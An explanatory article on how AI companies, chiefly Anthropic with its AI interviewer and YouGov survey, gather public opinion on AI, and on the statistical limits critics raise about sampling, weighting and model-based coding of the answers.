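# How AI companies use chat interviews and surveys to learn what the public thinks of AI, and how critics read their purposes

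## What have AI companies asked the public, and by what means?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) study the people who use it and, less often, the people who do not. They analyse what users type into chatbots, commission opinion polls and consult the public on how a chatbot ought to behave. Since late 2025 they have also used chatbots to interview people about AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, has done this on the largest scale. Over one week in December 2025, its software interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic said in *What 81,000 people want from AI* that it believed this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted, meaning one in which people answer in their own words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini, have run their own studies, mostly with usage records and questionnaires.

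Anthropic has asked people what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, which harms worry them, how much AI they want in their own jobs, whether government should regulate AI, whom they trust to make decisions about it, and how well their lives are going.

### Four ways to learn about people

The cheapest source of data for a company that runs a chatbot is its usage logs, the stored record of what people typed and what the chatbot replied. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* used software to sort 1.5 million conversations into categories, and no researcher read the messages. About 49% of messages were requests for information or advice, 40% were requests to carry out a task such as drafting or programming, and 11% were neither. Anthropic does similar work with Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio.

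Anthropic (2025) said it built its interviewing software because it could see what happened in conversations with Claude but not what people did with the output afterwards or how they felt about it. What people report can differ from what the logs show. In the software's first test, 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was helping them do tasks, and 35% said it was doing tasks for them. The company's logs of Claude use had shown a near-even split, 47% to 49%. The comparison is loose because the first pair of figures counts people, the second counts tasks, and the two groups of users were not the same. Anthropic also acknowledged that people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, or may think they are more involved than they are.

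The conventional way to ask the public is a poll with fixed questions. The Anthropic Public Record, a survey series Anthropic (2026) launched with the polling firm YouGov, put the same questions to 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them, and rated how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks. Because everyone sees the same wording, pollsters can compare answers across states and years. Polls can also reach people who have never used a chatbot, unlike logs or interviews with Claude users. But researchers have to think of the possible answers beforehand.

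An AI interviewer is a language model (the kind of AI that powers chatbots) instructed to ask a person planned questions in a chat and follow up on the answers. Anthropic's version, called Anthropic Interviewer, runs on Claude. Human interviewers can also ask follow-up questions, but few organisations can pay for thousands of such conversations. The follow-ups affect the results. In the 81,000-person study, many participants first talked about productivity, then talked about time with their families when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible for them.

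A company can also ask the public for advice on how a model should behave, whereas in polls and interviews people mostly describe themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals.

Researchers often combine these methods. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users through a questionnaire, interviews by AI and usage data, according to a Chinese news account, 新智元's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). As Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the usage data showed almost no relationship between wellbeing and time spent on Claude's main chat service. The questionnaire did show a relationship between wellbeing and using AI on purpose rather than out of habit. In the interviews, a quarter of participants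 aged 18 to 24 said AI had made one of their skills worse, against 7% of those aged 45 and over. These findings can't establish whether AI use affects wellbeing or the other way round. In an earlier study of emotional conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI similarly combined users' survey answers with an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions.

### Terms for reading the results

A free answer, which survey researchers also call open-ended, is a reply in the respondent's own words to a question such as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" In a multiple-choice answer, the respondent picks, ranks or rates items from a list the researcher wrote, such as the 17 hopes in the Anthropic Public Record.

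Researchers must sort open-ended answers into categories, a step known as coding, before they can count them. A Colombian office worker told Anthropic Interviewer that AI had made it possible, one Tuesday, to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. A coder might file that under "time freedom", one of nine categories of hope in the 81,000-person study, or read it as a story about efficiency at work and file it under "professional excellence". Claude did the coding in that study. It assigned each person one main hope but every worry they voiced, so the percentages for hopes add up to about 100, while those for worries may not.

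That study used an opt-in sample, meaning that Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account and people chose whether to take part. The alternative is to draw names at random from the whole population, but this is expensive and few online surveys attempt it. YouGov also relies on people who have signed up to its panel, but it sets quotas for characteristics such as age and education. It corrects the remaining imbalance by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. Suppose half of a population are women but only 40 of 100 respondents are. Counting each woman as 1.25 people and each man as about 0.83 makes the weighted sample half women. The Anthropic Public Record needed such a correction for geography, because YouGov aimed for roughly 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population.

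Weighting works only on characteristics that the pollster has measured, so it doesn't correct selection bias, the error that arises when the people who answer have different views from those who don't. If the 40 women in the example all replied because they love gadgets, counting each of them 1.25 times increases the error. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, a report for the German technology site heise, points out that everyone in the 81,000-person study already used AI, which may help explain why they saw more advantages than disadvantages. Selection bias can also arise during a study. Of the 2,192 people who answered Anthropic's wellbeing questionnaire in March 2026, only 624 answered again in September, and those who had grown tired of Claude may well have been among those who didn't.

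Respondents may also change their answers to fit what they think the researcher wants to hear, which is called a demand effect. Someone who is fond of Claude might soften a complaint about AI when Claude is asking.

A sponsor effect is a change in a study's questions, answers or reporting caused by who pays for it. It need not involve dishonesty. A company might ask what people hope AI will do for them without thinking to ask whether they would rather do without it. Anthropic conceded a version of this point when it explained why it let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data. It wrote that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions rather than those of independent researchers. Faisal reports that Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, also noted a conflict of interest in the wellbeing study but said the findings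 matched his own observations.

### The studies in order

In the first projects on this list, companies asked the public how AI should behave. From December 2025, they focused more on what people do with AI and what they think of it.

- May 2023: OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow.
- October 2023: Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the rules that their 1,000 or so American participants had favoured, along with a model trained on them.
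- April 2024: Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Stanford University published the results of a forum in which about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.
- August 2025: OpenAI reported on an exercise in which about 1,000 people around the world judged chatbot answers, and compared their judgements with its own written rules for its models.
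- December 2025: Anthropic tested Anthropic Interviewer on 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists and 125 in creative work, whom it had recruited through websites that offer small paid tasks.
- March 2026: Anthropic published the 81,000-person study, based on its interviews of the previous December.
- June 2026: Anthropic released the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov had questioned people in November and December 2025.
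- July 2026: With Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company opened a website for the public's questions about AI, released a film and promised to report what it did in response.
- September 2026: Google and its research partners published a study of how scientists use AI.
- November 2026: OpenAI published its own study of scientists, which included a survey.
- December 2026: Anthropic published its study of wellbeing among Claude users.

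The two studies of scientists both combined chat data with a survey. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 million interactions with Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the study. Those surveyed said AI let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, but about 45% also said the time they spent checking or correcting its answers limited its value.

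The two results perhaps confirm each other on the direction of the effect, but both sets of savings are people's own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom 许 quoted, doubted the OpenAI figures, arguing that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. The scientists in OpenAI's sample had also signed up for a programme that gave them the company's models free, so they are unlikely to be typical. The most quotable number, that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, is a forecast. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explained that respondents had imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI.

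Google and Microsoft also run ordinary polls. Google has worked with the polling firm Ipsos on surveys of public attitudes to AI, including one of 21,000 people in 21 countries. Microsoft has surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries about AI and their jobs for its *Work Trend Index*. Meta's best-known effort is the forum with Stanford, where people debated the questions in small groups before they answered.

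### The reasons the companies give, and three other readings

Anthropic's stated reasons are partly commercial. In December 2025 it said it wanted people's feedback to develop better products. Its Societal Impacts team is responsible for much of this research, and the company says on the team's web page that it uses the findings to change Claude's behaviour, create new tests of its models and improve its products.

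The companies also present the work as social science. Anthropic called people's interactions with AI "one of the great sociological questions of our time". In 2026 it brought its social and economic researchers together in the Anthropic Institute, whose stated goal is to tell the world what the company learns while building its most advanced systems. Liao and colleagues at OpenAI and Codreanu and colleagues at Google both start from the economic premise that scientific progress drives growth and that AI may speed it up. Codreanu and colleagues add that there is little data so far.

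The remaining reason is public input. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the companies building AI should not be the only ones to set its direction, and that they can better address the public's hopes and concerns if someone measures them clearly. A month later, it argued that as a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as to profit, it could not act in the public interest without understanding what the public hopes for and fears.

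One less charitable reading is that the studies are marketing. In a Hacker News discussion that the user dsr12 started, a commenter likened an Anthropic page about people's hopes for AI to a tobacco company vouching for its own product. Another is that they are political material, which lets a company present its preferred regulation as what the public wants. A conversation that invites someone to imagine what AI could do for them, or a web page of moving stories from people AI has helped, might persuade as well as inform.

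## How does an AI interviewer run and analyse thousands of interviews?

Anthropic Interviewer works in three stages: planning, interviewing and analysis. Claude does most of the work in each. Anthropic's researchers set each study's goal, edit the questions, analyse the results with Claude and decide what to publish.

### Planning and conducting the interviews

Planning begins with a system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation starts. For the pilot in December 2025, Anthropic's prompt gave Claude the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants and advice on interview plans from the company's user research team. Claude also received a research goal, which for scientists was to learn how AI fitted into their daily research, how much they trusted it and what stopped them using it more. Claude used all this to write questions and plan their order,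 and the researchers edited the plan before the interviews began.

Claude conducts each interview without a researcher present, following the finished plan and a second prompt on good interviewing practice. It reads each reply before writing the next question, so two people who get the same opening question may soon be discussing different things. Claude uses the plan to bring both conversations back to the same topics.

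Besides the scientists and creative workers, the pilot included 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic recruited everyone through websites that offer small paid tasks, but took only people who had another main job. In the general group, 17% worked in education and 16% in computing and mathematics. Almost half of the creative group were writers. Each person chatted with Claude by text for 10 to 15 minutes and filled in a questionnaire about their job and habits.

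The pilot's results therefore mix two kinds of percentages. In a questionnaire, 86% of general workers said AI saved them time. In conversation, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, and some of the other 31% might have reported it too if they had been asked about it in a questionnaire.

When Anthropic asked participants to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7, 97.6% gave at least a 5, and nearly as many said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. Anthropic's list of the pilot's weaknesses includes the lack of tone of voice and facial expression in a text chat, which means Claude may miss what a person feels.

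For the 81,000-person study, Anthropic used the same tool but recruited inside its own product. For one week, a pop-up invited Claude users whose accounts were at least two weeks old. One participant later published a transcript, *Anthropic Research Study*. Claude began by listing the topics and asking the participant not to share anything private, such as health details. It then asked what they had last used an AI chatbot for. They said they had been trying to find out why privacy software had broken their computer's wifi. Claude acknowledged this briefly and went on to the magic-wand question. Later, Claude asked participants two more set questions and improvised follow-ups around them. The first was whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision, and the second was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to it or to their values.

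More people took part than the headline number suggests. Citing the study's appendix, the blogger benn reports in *Compacting* that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews (29%) for being "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Any online study has to discard junk responses, but people who don't care much about AI also tend to give minimal answers, so this filter may have removed some of them too.

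### From a conversation to a percentage

Anthropic needed categories before Claude could count answers. According to the appendix, as benn quotes it, the company first ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar answers without a preset list, and derived its categories from those groups. Claude then read every transcript again as a classifier, with instructions to assign labels from the finished list. Respondents' answers therefore shaped the list, but somebody still had to decide where one group ended and what to call it.

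An invented interview shows what happens next. A bookkeeper tells Claude that she would have AI match payments to invoices. Claude asks what that would do for her, and she says she could leave at four and fetch her son from school. AI has already helped a little, since it drafts her letters to late payers. But a chatbot once made up a tax rule, she expects firms to stop hiring trainees, and she has noticed that she no longer spots a wrong total at a glance. Under Anthropic's categories, her interview might yield these labels:

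| What the bookkeeper says | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| She would leave at four and fetch her son | Time freedom | One main hope per person |
| AI drafts her letters | Productivity | One kind of experience per person |
| A chatbot made up a tax rule | Unreliability | As many worries as she voices |
| Firms will stop hiring trainees | Jobs and economy | As many worries as she voices |
| She no longer spots wrong totals | Cognitive atrophy | As many worries as she voices |
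| On the whole she is favourable, with reservations | 5 out of 7 | 5 or more counts as positive |

Her hope is hard to label, because faster bookkeeping also fits "professional excellence". Suppose ten people give answers like hers and Claude classifies time as the main wish for six of them. The published result would be 60% for time freedom and 40% for professional excellence. If Claude could apply both labels, the result would be 100% for each. The 40% is the share whose main wish was better work, so a reader who takes it as the share who wanted better work at all would greatly underestimate that group.

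In Anthropic's interviews, time freedom was the main hope of 11% of participants, but a separate analysis by Claude found a substantial mention of saving time as a benefit of AI in half of the interviews. Learning was the main hope of 8%, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit. Part of the difference is because "saving time" covers more than wanting free time with one's family. The rest is because the separate analysis counted every benefit a person mentioned instead of a single main hope.

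Claude could record several worries for each person, so the percentages for the 13 largest categories add up to about 194. The average participant voiced 2.3 worries. Unreliability was the most common, at 27%, but it may not be the one that troubles people most. Anthropic pointed out that many people mentioned it alongside other concerns, and that worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. The ranking might have been different if Claude had picked one main worry per person.

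Claude rated the attitude in each transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted scores of 5 or more as positive, which came to 67% of participants worldwide. The bookkeeper's lukewarm 5 therefore counts as much as an enthusiast's 7. A regional chart in the same study gives the average rate of negative sentiment as 33%. The two figures add up to 100%, leaving nobody neutral, so Anthropic apparently counted the midpoint score of 4 as negative in the chart.

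Anthropic also had Claude choose quotations by pulling representative passages from the transcripts. A small team of researchers then worked with versions stripped of personal details, and people checked the quotes selected for publication again for anything that might identify the speaker. These steps protect privacy, but they don't check whether a quote is typical of its category.

### How accurate is the coding?

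The appendix to the 81,000-person study, as quoted by benn, describes the classifiers as "hand-validated". This implies that people compared some of Claude's labels with their own reading, but the phrase gives no error rate. Anthropic did publish agreement rates in its appendix to a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude. Human raters and Claude agreed on 84.3% of labels for the type of conversation, 89.8% for whether Claude had pushed back against the user and 93.9% for a filter that screened out content creation.

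Raw agreement of this sort can flatter a coder. Suppose nine in ten answers don't mention a particular worry. Two coders who hand out labels at random, in those proportions, will still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two coders in the example agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

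Language models come fairly close to people by this measure. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two human raters and a model made the same yes-or-no judgement about open-ended survey answers. On 100 answers drawn at random, kappa was 0.80 between the two humans, and 0.71 and 0.66 between the model and each human. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, and the interval around the 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.93. Across the full set of 200 answers, the model agreed better with the rater who had written its instructions, which suggests that a classifier partly reproduces the reading of whoever wrote the prompt.

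That task came with a codebook, a written list of categories and rules for applying them. Creating the categories is harder. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), five people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each did this for 903 open answers from a survey of European doctoral students. The paper measured agreement with the Adjusted Rand Index, which compares how two coders group the same answers, whatever they call the groups, and runs from about 0 for chance to 1 for identical results. The model scored 0.61 against the humans when it assigned codes and 0.54 when it combined codes into broader themes. The humans scored 0.68 among themselves. So the model agreed with the humans somewhat less than they agreed with one another, but they also disagreed a good deal about what the students had written. Results varied widely from question to question.

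Other tests give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models worked from ready-made codes and matched the answers settled by experts 87% to 93% of the time. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google coded 756 written survey answers with the same codebook, and all three gave identical sets of labels to only 58.9% of them. An answer could have several labels, and a difference in any one counted as a mismatch. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews older studies and finds that models approach human accuracy on open survey answers but do worse than people at identifying how a text frames an issue.

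*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) is the test closest to Anthropic's situation, because its material also came from an AI interviewer. It used 668 interviews from one organisation, on subjects such as AI training and employee engagement, split into 13,166 short passages. Eight models, four of them versions of Claude, each read the same 15 interviews and wrote a codebook for each of six themes. Every model then coded all the passages three times with its own codebook and three times with a shared one written by Claude Opus 4.8.

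The models produced markedly different categories, and the average number of codes per theme ranged from 15 to 25 across models. Each model applied a codebook fairly consistently, and its three runs agreed at between 0.76 and 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that gives partial credit for overlapping labels. Different models using the shared codebook agreed at only about 0.69. Tamme and colleagues did not compare any of this with human coding, so their results don't show which model was right. But if a company runs one model over its interviews several times and gets the same answer, it still has little evidence of whether another model would code them differently.

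None of these tests used Anthropic's transcripts or categories. If their results apply here, Claude is probably good at recognising a plainly stated worry ("it made up a tax rule") and less good at judgements such as which of two wishes matters more to someone. The nine hopes also depend on how the clustering and Anthropic's researchers grouped the answers, and another team might have grouped them differently.

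The large sample doesn't correct classification errors. Suppose 5% of people hold some worry, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else. It would be right about 97% of the time, yet it would estimate that 7.35% of people hold the worry, almost one and a half times the true figure. Interviewing ten times as many people would give the same 7.35%. These errors matter most for small categories, such as the 6.7% of participants whom Claude recorded as worried about existential risk, and much less for a finding such as the popularity of time-saving.

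### The economics report and the charge of circularity

In April 2026 two Anthropic researchers, Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang, reused the interviews to study work. Their report, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), relied on Claude much more heavily than the original study had. The interview had no set questions about many of the things they wanted to measure, so they had Claude infer interviewees' occupation, career stage, productivity gains and fear of losing their job from what they happened to mention.

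Massenkoff and Huang then compared fear of job loss with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10 percentage points more exposure, the share of people who said AI was replacing them, or soon would, rose by 1.3 points. People early in their careers worried more than senior ones. Claude also scored each person on productivity from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.1, which the report describes as "substantially more productive".

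The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* objects that people who like Claude enough to answer a survey talk to Claude, inside Claude's own app, about tools like Claude. In its account, Claude then scores how much they have benefited, and Anthropic's staff analyse and review the result. "The vendor is the source, the scribe, and the arbiter," the post concludes. It also cites the report's footnotes, which show that only 11% of participants had stated their occupation. Claude guessed it for another 28% and could not assign one to the remaining 61%. The footnotes also show that the researchers redefined the points on the productivity scale after an earlier version produced almost nothing but 6s and 7s.

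The scale deserves the criticism more than the scorer does. On the new version, 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 are all gains. Someone who does a four-hour job in two hours gets a 5. Stretching a scale is reasonable when all the answers bunch at one end, but readers who assume that 4 is neutral, as on most seven-point scales, will misread the average of 5.1. The average also leaves out the 42% of participants who gave no clear indication either way. People whose work AI had barely affected had less reason to bring the subject up, so those left out may well have gained less than the rest.

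It is less clear that using Claude as the scorer inflated the results. One participant said a website that used to take months had taken four or five days, and Claude scored that a 7. A human coder or a rival company's model following the same rules would surely have given the same score. A bias in favour of Claude would have to appear in vaguer answers, where the coder has some discretion. Tamme and colleagues found enough disagreement between models to make this worth checking, but they caution that their design can't isolate a model's preference for its own work.

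Part of Anthropic's best reply is in the report itself. Massenkoff and Huang warned that Claude's inferences could be wrong, that their participants might be unusually inclined to see benefits for themselves, and that surveys with direct questions were needed to confirm the findings. An online summary, also titled *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, notes that they repeated parts of the analysis with only the people who had stated their occupation, about 11% of the total, or nearly 9,000 people. This check removes the guessed occupations, but Claude still judged how worried those people were.

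The interviews also produced unfavourable findings, contrary to flyingpenguin's assertion that the design lets only favourable ones through. People with the greatest speedups were the most worried about their jobs, apart from those whom AI had slowed down, who were also anxious. Among participants who identified who gained from their higher productivity, 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. The original study, which used the same methods, found that 19% of people felt AI hadn't delivered what they wanted. A system built purely to praise the product would not have produced these findings, but the design could still have a milder bias towards favourable ones.

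An earlier paper by Massenkoff thanked four outside labour scholars for comments, including Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, but the April report thanked only people whom Flyingpenguin identifies as Anthropic staff. The blog infers that the company dropped Humlum because he had found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours in a study of 25,000 Danish workers. This is a fairly weak guess, since people can feel faster at work while their pay and hours stay the same, but the blog's complaint about the lack of outside review is fair without it.

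Outsiders could test the circularity charge by having people and other companies' models code the same transcripts. They can do this for the pilot, because Anthropic released its transcripts with the participants' consent. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy terms let it share answers with outside researchers and journalists, consistent with participants' choices. The terms also let the company combine answers with summaries of a person's use of Claude, which would give future studies firmer evidence than self-reported productivity. In 2026, Anthropic gave three outside groups access to usage data but not to the interviews.

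### Is this qualitative research?

Some researchers would object to the method even if every label were correct. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three specialists in qualitative research at Penn State, accept in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that Anthropic Interviewer collects qualitative data. But they deny that this amounts to qualitative inquiry, which they understand as working out with another person what an experience means to them.

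They argue largely from two ideas in the field, positionality and reflexivity. Positionality is the way a researcher's background and relation to the people under study shape the research. They suggest that someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more easily with an interviewer who did too, and that such an interviewer will know which remarks to follow up. Reflexivity is the habit of examining this influence and telling readers about it. Cotter and colleagues, for example, describe asking themselves how being professors affects what students are willing to tell them. Claude has no life history to draw on or disclose. It has leanings from its training data and developers, but it can't account for them as a researcher would. They also note that Anthropic did not publish the instructions behind the follow-up questions in the 81,000-person study.

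Their argument that Claude executes tasks and doesn't hold a conversation, because it works from fixed instructions, seems weaker. Human interviewers usually carry a list of questions too, and Claude writes its follow-ups in response to what it reads. People can judge how well it does this. For *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three annotators with experience in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts from AI-led interviews, half of them with simulated participants, on qualities such as rapport, adaptiveness and leading questions. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and a Google model's ratings matched theirs about as closely. If experienced people don't fully agree on whether an interviewer built rapport, it is hard to be sure that a machine never does.

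The point about reflexivity is stronger, though it applies to Anthropic's staff as much as to Claude. They chose to ask for a positive vision first, decided on the categories, and have a stake in the answers. In the pilot, Anthropic acknowledged that its analysis reflected its researchers' interests and perspectives, and that others might draw different conclusions from the same interviews. A qualitative researcher would want to know what those interests were and where they affected the analysis.

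How much the dispute matters depends on what the interviews are for. The study works as a very large survey with open questions, and an interviewer doesn't need a life history to find out roughly how many Claude users bring up job losses. But Anthropic also says the format helps explain *why* people use AI as they do, and a ten-minute chat with one or two follow-ups is a thin basis for that compared with the hours an ethnographer might spend with one family. Fadi Najadat, commenting under the Penn State article, agreed with it but asked how else anyone could interview 80,000 people in so many countries. Human researchers would more likely interview 40 people at length and learn different things.

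Benn doubts that anyone has listened, in the way researchers on an earlier study did, when a model holds the conversation and another pass of the model summarises it. Anthropic had named that study, the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, as one of the largest earlier qualitative studies, with about 60,000 participants in the late 1990s. Benn went back to its reports and read that field researchers had written up notes until dawn and that a note-taker in Bosnia had wept during a discussion. Researchers in Uzbekistan called the sympathy they had gained for their own people the study's most important finding.

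Anthropic's researchers read some of what people wrote and said it had moved them. One participant wrote in *anthropic research subject #80,508* that the published results were unsurprising but more or less matched their own feelings. Reading every transcript would have been a large job but perhaps not an impossible one, since at five minutes each it would take one person a little over three years of full-time work.

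## Whose views do these studies capture?

The 81,000-person study records the opinions of people who already used Claude and accepted a pop-up invitation to talk about AI. The Anthropic Public Record comes much closer to representing the American public, but it also relies on volunteers, who belong to YouGov's panel. Both samples are huge, but size alone doesn't remove any bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

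### Who could take part

Anthropic showed its pop-up to people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, its plans for individuals. It doesn't offer the interviewer to customers of Claude for Work, its product for organisations, or to developers who connect their own software to Claude. A nurse whose hospital provides Claude could therefore join only if she also had a personal account. Anthropic's Massenkoff and Huang acknowledged that people with personal accounts may be more likely to think AI's benefits go to themselves.

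Few Americans could have received the invitation. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that in November 2025, a month before the interviews, 38% of US adults never used AI in everyday life and 45% never used it at work (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, found that by February 2026 about half of adults used chatbots, but only 6% had used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT (cited in AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*).

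The sample also overrepresents North America and Western Europe, where about 38,000 of the 80,508 participants lived. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have roughly two-fifths of the world's people, but only about 7,000 participants lived there. Anthropic wrote that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively", but its regional figures average to 67% only if every participant is weighted equally. Weighting regions by population would raise the figure slightly, because participants in poorer regions were more positive. About 76% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa viewed AI positively, compared with 65.5% in North America.

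For the Public Record, YouGov drew 52 samples, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most samples and 500 in Puerto Rico and five thinly populated states. Anthropic reports that the final samples ranged from 232 people in Alaska to 1,902 in New York. Each sample had quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity.

### What weighting can and can't repair

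The Public Record weights its responses to match census figures for the same characteristics and for state, which can correct some distortions. Anthropic found that worry about job loss rose with education and was almost 10 points more common among postgraduates than among people with no more than a high school education. Without weights, a panel with too many postgraduates would exaggerate the public's worry.

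The survey covers only people who are online, but its results are weighted to match the whole resident population aged 16 and over. The weights don't include AI use or attitudes to technology, so if panel members are more likely to use AI than other people of their age and education, the weighted results will include too many AI users. For example, a retired bus driver in Ohio who fills in online surveys has to stand in for retired bus drivers who never would, and who may well be less comfortable with technology.

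For reasons like these, the economist Max Roser left out every poll based on an opt-in panel when he compared American surveys about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives an example of how wrong such a poll can be. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its own panel, whose members it recruits at random, and got 3%. Weighting by age wouldn't have fixed the error, because it came from the answers of respondents who were young or said they were.

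Roser's rule would also exclude the Public Record, which may be too strict for its main findings. YouGov often asks about the pace of AI development, and so do pollsters with random panels. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% from a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The dates and wording differ, and Pew let people answer "not sure", which 16% did. But the results from YouGov's panel were roughly the same as those from the random panels, and if anything showed more worry. A finding that most Americans worry about job loss is probably reliable, but findings that a few per cent of a small group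 hold an unusual opinion, as in the Holocaust poll, deserve much more suspicion.

### What the margin of error leaves out

A margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray through chance alone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50%, the Public Record's 51,993 respondents would give a margin of 0.43 points. Anthropic states 0.6. The larger figure is the more honest one, because weighting has a cost. New York has nearly 6% of the population but supplied under 4% of the respondents, so each New Yorker has to count about 1.6 times on average, while each Alaskan counts about half. Whatever is odd about a particular New Yorker counts 1.6 times too. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, where w is each respondent's weight:

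n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the earlier example of 40 women and 60 men, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 96. The Public Record's weights vary much more. Based on its rounded margin of error of 0.6 points, its 51,993 respondents provide about as much information as 27,000 drawn at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a random panel, shows the same effect. Weighting raises its margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.48.

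The 81,000-person study does even better on this measure. With 80,508 people, chance would move a result of 50% by only about 0.35 percentage points. But the formula assumes that everyone was equally likely to take part.

Suppose a million Claude users see the pop-up, and half of them feel positive about AI. If 10% of the positive users take part but only 5% of the others, Anthropic interviews 50,000 positive people and 25,000 others. It finds that 67% of participants are positive, which is 17 points higher than the share among all the users invited. Inviting ten million users would shrink the random error to almost nothing, but the result would still be 17 points too high. A random sample of just nine users would typically miss by about the same amount.

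This is an illustration with invented response rates. The result happens to equal the 67% that the real study reported, but that doesn't mean only half of Claude users are positive. The same 67% is compatible with quite different truths, depending on who was keener to talk:

| Positive users' likelihood of taking part, compared with others | True share of positive users if the study finds 67% |
|---|---|
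| Half as likely | 80% |
| Equally likely | 67% |
| One and a half times as likely | 58% |
| Twice as likely | 50% |
| Three times as likely | 40% |

The top row could be right, since annoyed customers also like to give feedback. The interviews can't show which row is right, because the people who ignored the pop-up left no answers. The error also concerns only Claude users. People who don't use AI had no chance of taking part, and weighting can't make up for a group with no members in the sample.

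### How the results compare with polls of the public

Independent polls of Americans found much less positive views than Anthropic's North American interviews, which were 65.5% positive. All five random-sample surveys that Roser collected found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 10% thought it was positive. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

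Some of this gap comes from the form of the question. Most people told Ipsos that the effect was mixed, and 37% gave Pew a middle answer, whereas Anthropic scored everyone as either positive or not. Quinnipiac University's poll is a fairer comparison because nearly everyone took a side, with 34% expecting AI to do more good than harm and 55% expecting the reverse. That positive share is still only about half of Anthropic's.

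The worldwide 67% is better compared with global polls than with American ones. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the polling firm Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of people worldwide thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, though 52% also said these products made them nervous. But when the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in spring 2025 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, more said they were concerned. So 67% may be moderately or well above world opinion, depending on the survey question used for comparison.

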